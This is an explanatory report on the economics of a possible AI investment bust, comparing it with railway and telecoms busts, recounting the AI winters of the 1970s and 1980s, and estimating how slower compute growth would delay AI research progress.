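A more basic objection is that Perez's five surges all involved technologies that succeeded. People remember them because they transformed the economy, so each was bound to have something like a deployment period. A technology that attracted a lot of money and then led nowhere would not be on the list. In the 1830s, for example, promoters also sought money for trains powered by sails and rockets. The five surges therefore show that a golden age can follow a crash, but not how likely one is.

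### What an AI bust would leave behind

A railway company that went bankrupt in 1850 left a line that its next owner could use for decades, but most AI spending buys chips and other equipment that wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion in roughly the same proportions as Microsoft, with $75 billion going to chips that lose their value evenly over six years and $25 billion to buildings and power connections that last thirty. If a glut leaves the whole site idle, its accounting value falls to $60 billion after three years and $20 billion after six, when only the buildings and connections have any value left. A railway or fibre network that cost $100 billion and lasted thirty years would still have an accounting value of $80 billion after six years.

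But a glut also ends sooner when equipment wears out quickly. If an industry has three times the capacity it needs, demand grows by 15% a year and a fifth of the capacity wears out each year, demand catches up in about three years. If only 2.5% wears out each year, as might be true of railway track, it takes almost seven. An AI bust could therefore be shorter than the telecoms bust but waste more of what companies had built.

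A chip's accounting life is only a rough guide to how long it stays useful. An old chip still works, and better methods let it do more, just as better equipment let old fibre carry more data. If software doubles the useful work each chip can do, a four-year-old chip benefits along with a new one. In a glut, however, this adds to the supply of computing and lowers the rent the chip's owner can charge.

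Unlike buried fibre, a chip also needs electricity. If a site can draw only 100 megawatts and new chips do three times as much work per unit of power, the owner can triple the site's output by replacing the old chips. A power shortage therefore makes old chips obsolete sooner. In a glut, power is easier to get and owners are in less of a hurry to buy new chips, so they may keep the old ones running as long as what customers pay covers the cost of electricity.

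Power connections are probably the closest thing in AI to railway track. They take years to obtain, and an owner can use them for each new generation of chips or sell the site to another business that needs a lot of electricity. Buildings are less flexible because later chips may need different cooling or stronger floors, and a data centre in a remote place is worth little if computing companies no longer want it. Even so, a developer who bought a vacant data centre with a power connection after a bust could install new chips much faster than one who started with undeveloped land.

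If these long-lived assets make up about a quarter of AI spending, they could be a useful legacy, but a much smaller one, relative to the money spent, than railway investors left. The legacy of the chips would mainly be the models and methods that developers had created with them.

Odlyzko also doubts the comparison with railways because people in the 1840s at least understood how railways worked and what they were for, whereas with generative AI, he told Harford, "we are losing contact with reality". This seems too harsh for late 2026, when AI developers have plenty of paying customers. But the railways had plenty of paying customers too. Their investors correctly predicted that people would want to travel by train, but overestimated how much each new mile would earn.

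### Does it help if profitable companies pay?

Much of the money for AI data centres comes from some of the world's most profitable companies, while many telecoms carriers relied on debt that they could repay only if traffic grew as fast as they hoped. A company with large profits from advertising or software can write off a data centre and keep operating, without having to sell its equipment for 13 cents on the dollar.

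Profits do less to prevent overbuilding. Britain's established railways were paying good dividends when the boom began, and they took part enthusiastically. Their average network grew from 36 miles in 1843 to 153 in 1850, partly through mergers, while profit per mile fell by about a third. Profits may even encourage overbuilding, because a company that can pay for a project itself doesn't have to persuade a lender.

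A profitable company can also cut its spending quickly. After 2000, heavily indebted telephone companies such as Deutsche Telekom and France Telecom survived by refinancing their debts, selling assets and sharply reducing investment. Their customers kept their phone service, but their equipment suppliers lost orders. Chip makers could likewise lose orders in an AI bust, even if no large company went bankrupt.

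Who bears the losses affects how far a bust spreads. Quinn told Harford that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they did in the railway bubble of the 1840s. Individual shareholders paid for almost all of the construction and took the losses. In AI, the largest companies' shareholders could absorb large losses, but this protection has weakened as companies have borrowed more. The smaller firms that rent out chips look more like the telecoms carriers of 2000, since they have no other business to support them if rents fall.

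## What would a fall in investment do to AI research?

Funding for AI research has dried up before. Histories of the field usually describe two "AI winters", one in the mid-1970s and another that began in the late 1980s. Research continued through both, but Britain took about ten years to recover from the first, and attendance at AI conferences took about 25 years to return to its 1986 peak. AI research needs far more computing power now than it did then, so it has more to lose from a fall in investment, although chips that had already been bought would keep working.

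### The cuts of the 1970s

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, a field he had never worked in. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) divided their work into three categories. The first two were advanced automation, such as machines that read handwriting, and computer modelling of the brain and nervous system. Lighthill thought both had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. The third was a "bridge" between them, mostly robot-building, and he found few good reasons to fund it. He argued that without the bridge there was no case for treating AI as one field.

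Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, according to Bushell (2025) in *Brain boxes*. Slow progress was only part of the reason. Howe (2007) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that the council commissioned the review after learning how badly the senior staff got on at Edinburgh's AI laboratory, the most important in the country. According to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, the review was meant to justify withdrawing money from one of them, Donald Michie.

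The university then broke up the group. Michie got a separate unit, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had sided with Lighthill, left for Sussex. A small department kept working on automated reasoning and programs that helped children learn. One of its members, David Warren, developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that strongly influenced Japan's large AI project of the 1980s. Britain responded to that project in 1983 with its own funding scheme, the Alvey Programme, and the department's academic staff soon grew from 4 to 15.

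The American cuts were more selective. In 1969 Congress limited the Defense Department's basic research to work with a direct military use. DARPA, the department's research agency, which paid for most American AI research, moved money out of robotics and demanded more tangible results, but its funding for the three leading universities hardly fell, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

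DARPA had also spent $3 million a year for five years on speech recognition, but refused to fund a second phase after a dispute over whether the researchers had met their goals. IBM continued its own research and hired James and Janet Baker, who had developed a promising statistical method on the DARPA programme. They later moved to a subsidiary of Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition in less than three years. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984. Dragon launched its program for dictating at normal speed in 1997, more than twenty years after the Bakers left university.

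The term "AI winter" may not fit the 1970s, because membership of the main American group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM. The funding cuts fell mostly on a few famous laboratories, and their members' later speeches and memoirs may be why the period is remembered as a winter.

### The collapse of expert systems

The boom of the 1980s was based on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human experts. The computer maker DEC used the best-known one, XCON, to work out the parts needed for each customer's order. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year in expert systems, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). Some also bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming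 language that most AI researchers used.

Expert systems needed many technical staff to maintain them. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that DEC had 59 people doing this work by 1989. Few other companies could afford that. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, found that AI firms had often sold tools to customers who wanted finished products and didn't know how to use the tools. Meanwhile, cheaper general-purpose computers from companies such as Sun Microsystems destroyed the market for Lisp machines.

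Public funding took longer to fall. DARPA announced a $1 billion, ten-year computing programme in 1983, and total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. But DARPA abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and cut its basic AI research from $44 million to $36 million in 1988. The budget that included this research then fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

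Professors mostly kept their jobs, and universities don't seem to have dropped their AI courses. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for graduate students and junior researchers. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that conference attendance kept falling until about 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Attendance probably fell more than research did, because some people continued their work under other names, such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". In South Korea, however, AI funding and the number of AI papers rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

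The loss of faith in expert systems also made room for other ideas. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential method for training neural networks with several layers, the forerunners of today's AI models. Ten years later, banks were using neural networks from Bell Labs to read cheques. Judea Pearl developed a way for programs to reason with probabilities, and the field widely adopted it in the 1990s.

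Research has increasingly focused on large language models, and it might diversify in the same way after another bust. Senator counted 2 papers with large language models in their titles at a leading AI conference in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. But a professor who lost a grant in 1990 could still do useful work on an ordinary computer. Large models need far more equipment, which is partly why much research has moved from universities to companies, and a company can close a research project much faster than a university can dismiss a professor.

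### How money becomes research

AI developers spend part of the money they get from customers and investors on computing power to answer customers' requests, and much of the rest on research staff, experiments and training new models. Most research computing goes on experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training accounts for only a tenth of research computing. A developer that cut spending on everything except its next big training run would therefore be cutting most of the work that leads to better methods.

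Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from customers, spends $12 billion on serving them and running the business, and raises $24 billion from investors. That leaves $32 billion for research. If investors stop investing, the research budget falls to $8 billion, a cut of 75%, even though no customer has left. If revenue and running costs both grow by half the next year, the budget recovers only to $12 billion.

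A fall in investment would hurt some developers much more than others. Google can pay for research out of its advertising profits, but a developer that depends on new investors every year might have to cut its research almost immediately.

The public might not notice a slowdown in research for a while. Models already in training when budgets fell would still come out, so test scores could keep rising for months.

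### When compute grows more slowly

Investment doesn't have to fall for research to slow down. The compute used to train leading models has been growing about fourfold a year. The time it takes to grow a hundredfold is

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Training compute would take 3.3 years to grow a hundredfold if it quadrupled each year, and 11.4 years if it grew 1.5-fold each year. At the slower rate, a developer that expected to train a model with a hundred times today's compute in spring 2030 would have to wait until spring 2038.

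Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much such a slowdown would delay progress on METR's time horizons. They start from two relationships:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly growth in A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

C is the compute used for training and A is the efficiency of the methods, so A × C measures how much a training run can achieve. E is the compute used for experiments. The constant λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

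A slowdown in compute reduces progress both directly, by limiting training, and indirectly, by limiting the experiments that produce better methods. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute. Because time horizons and compute both grew at roughly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional. If the logarithm of compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of time horizons.

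As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use nearly the same methods, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, and this relationship was fairly steady over four orders of magnitude. It seemed to weaken a little for the largest models, and the researchers don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

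The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the old trend implied. Harder targets are delayed longer because models have further to go when the slowdown begins. If returns to compute also diminish, as results from the largest models hinted they might, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

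Those dates are already outdated because they extend METR's original seven-month doubling time. By November 2026 the best models could do tasks that take a person a working week. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month around July 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection would begin, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. It would instead delay whatever models still couldn't do in 2028.

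The assumption that compute limits research more than labour does also looks weaker now. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that AI itself speeds up research. When they accounted for human staff, they found that halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that do research run on chips, so a compute shortage would also reduce how much AI labour a developer could use.

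### What would soften a fall

Most of the existing computing power would remain. In the earlier example of an investment cycle, the industry had 150 units of capacity after investing 70, and lost a fifth of its capacity each year. Investing 30 units a year would keep capacity at 150, so investment would have to fall by more than 57% before capacity shrank. If investment stayed at 70, capacity would keep growing towards 350 units. Newer chips also do more work for the same money, so real computing power would grow faster than in this example.

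Flat or slowly growing capacity would still be a big change for research, which has become used to fourfold growth. The equations above give a rough idea of what would happen if research compute stopped growing altogether. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. Suppose that was the pace before the freeze, that compute had been growing fourfold a year, and that β is 1, which means that the same number of experiments always adds the same absolute amount of efficiency:

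| Years after the freeze | Efficiency of methods | Time horizon | Time horizon without the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 times | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 | 3.5 times | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 5 | 7.3 times | 2.5 times | about 400 times |

Progress continues, but five years of it equal less than one year at the old pace. More AI labour would improve these numbers, while methods that work well only at large scale, as the transformer did, would make them worse.

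Some researchers might gain from a fall in investment. If a glut halved the cost of renting chips, a university department whose budget had fallen by 30% could afford 40% more computing than before. A developer that had signed a long lease at the old price would not benefit. After the last boom, cheaper computers also helped researchers, who no longer needed a Lisp machine.

A developer with a small budget could concentrate on medium-sized models and on getting better results from the models it already had. CSET noted that users of freely available models preferred medium-sized ones even when larger, more powerful models from the same provider were also free.

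### What would make it worse

Cancelling a long project wastes the time already spent on it. Suppose a data centre takes three years to build, and its owner cancels it after two. If the owner changes its mind a year later and has to start again, the site opens three years late. If the owner had paused work for that year and then resumed, the site would open only one year late.

Research teams are also slow to rebuild. Huge training runs require knowledge that people pick up on the job and don't always write down. If a company lets its team go, the members may join several rivals or leave AI. Edinburgh's department could grow again only after a decade, and it needed new government money to do so. Scattered researchers can keep a good idea alive, as the Bakers did, but the Bakers had to move three times to do it.

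A cut in research can also reduce revenue. AI prices fall so quickly that if a developer stops improving its models, customers can soon get most of what it sells for less elsewhere. The lost revenue then forces it to cut research further. This spiral would be worst for a developer whose rivals kept spending, because if all of them cut back together, customers would have fewer better models to switch to.

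### A pause, a drought or a change of priorities

A brief correction would probably do little lasting damage. If research compute stayed flat for a year and then resumed growing fourfold a year, it would be one year behind its old schedule. Developers could make up some of the lost time if they could rent plenty of idle chips when funding returned. Use of railways and telecoms networks kept growing after the investment busts in those industries, and growing use of AI would give investors a reason to come back.

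A long slump in investment would be far more serious. If compute grew by only 1.5-fold a year for five years, it would rise about 7.6-fold instead of about a thousandfold, and end up three and a half years behind schedule. Teams would also have time to break up, and students would have time to choose other subjects. The slump of the 1990s did much of its damage this way, by reducing the number of openings for young researchers.

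Developers could also cut research without spending less, by using their chips to serve customers instead. Suppose a developer used 60 units of compute for research and 40 for customers, then moved 40 units from research to customers. It could serve twice as many requests, but its research compute would fall by two-thirds. Adoption and revenue would rise, so anyone who watched only those would miss the slowdown in research. This would be the easiest kind of slowdown to reverse, because the developer would still have its chips and perhaps its researchers.

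Early signs of such a shift can be misleading. In 2024, Leicht thought funders were already moving money from more capable models to cheaper, more marketable ones, and CSET once saw signs that growth in compute for the largest models was slowing, but a huge rise in investment followed.

### Mistaking a plateau for the end

Leicht's main concern is that governments would mistake a plateau for the end of progress and stop listening to warnings. He thinks a plateau would probably be temporary, whether the cause was financial or technical, because cheaper computing and better methods would eventually make AI profitable enough to attract investors again. In the meantime, companies would press governments to loosen the rules so that progress could resume.

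Leicht argues that the risks could build up unseen during this period. He asks readers to imagine that the language models of 2024 had arrived when computing was 100 times cheaper. Developers could have scaled them up much faster, and governments would have had much less time to respond. If compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase is equivalent to 3.3 years of growth, available almost at once.

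Wider adoption would also make a new model's faults more harmful. Mistakes by the first chatbots did little damage because hardly anyone relied on them, but after a plateau many firms would already depend on AI. If the new model worked on different principles, safety methods designed for older models might not work on it.

The history of neural networks gives this argument some support. Researchers had a good training method in 1986, but computing power and data were scarce, and the major advance in image recognition didn't come until 2012. Computing had become much cheaper during the AI winter, largely because people were buying computers for other reasons. Leicht expects chips to keep improving through an AI slump because many industries need them, but most of Nvidia's revenue now comes from AI. A slump in AI investment could slow the improvement of chips as well, which would make the eventual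 rebound less sudden.

A plateau can also be the end of a particular technology. Expert systems never regained their old importance, although software companies built rules like theirs into databases and other products. AI revived through a different approach that most of the field's leaders had dismissed.

Governments could try to find out which kind of plateau they were in. If money had run short but methods were still improving, new models would keep getting better at a fixed training budget, whereas those gains would fade as well if researchers had run out of ideas. Regulators could use Ho and colleagues' method for comparing models across benchmarks to estimate efficiency gains separately from growth in compute. Tracking both would make them less likely to mistake a shortage of money for a limit on what AI can do.
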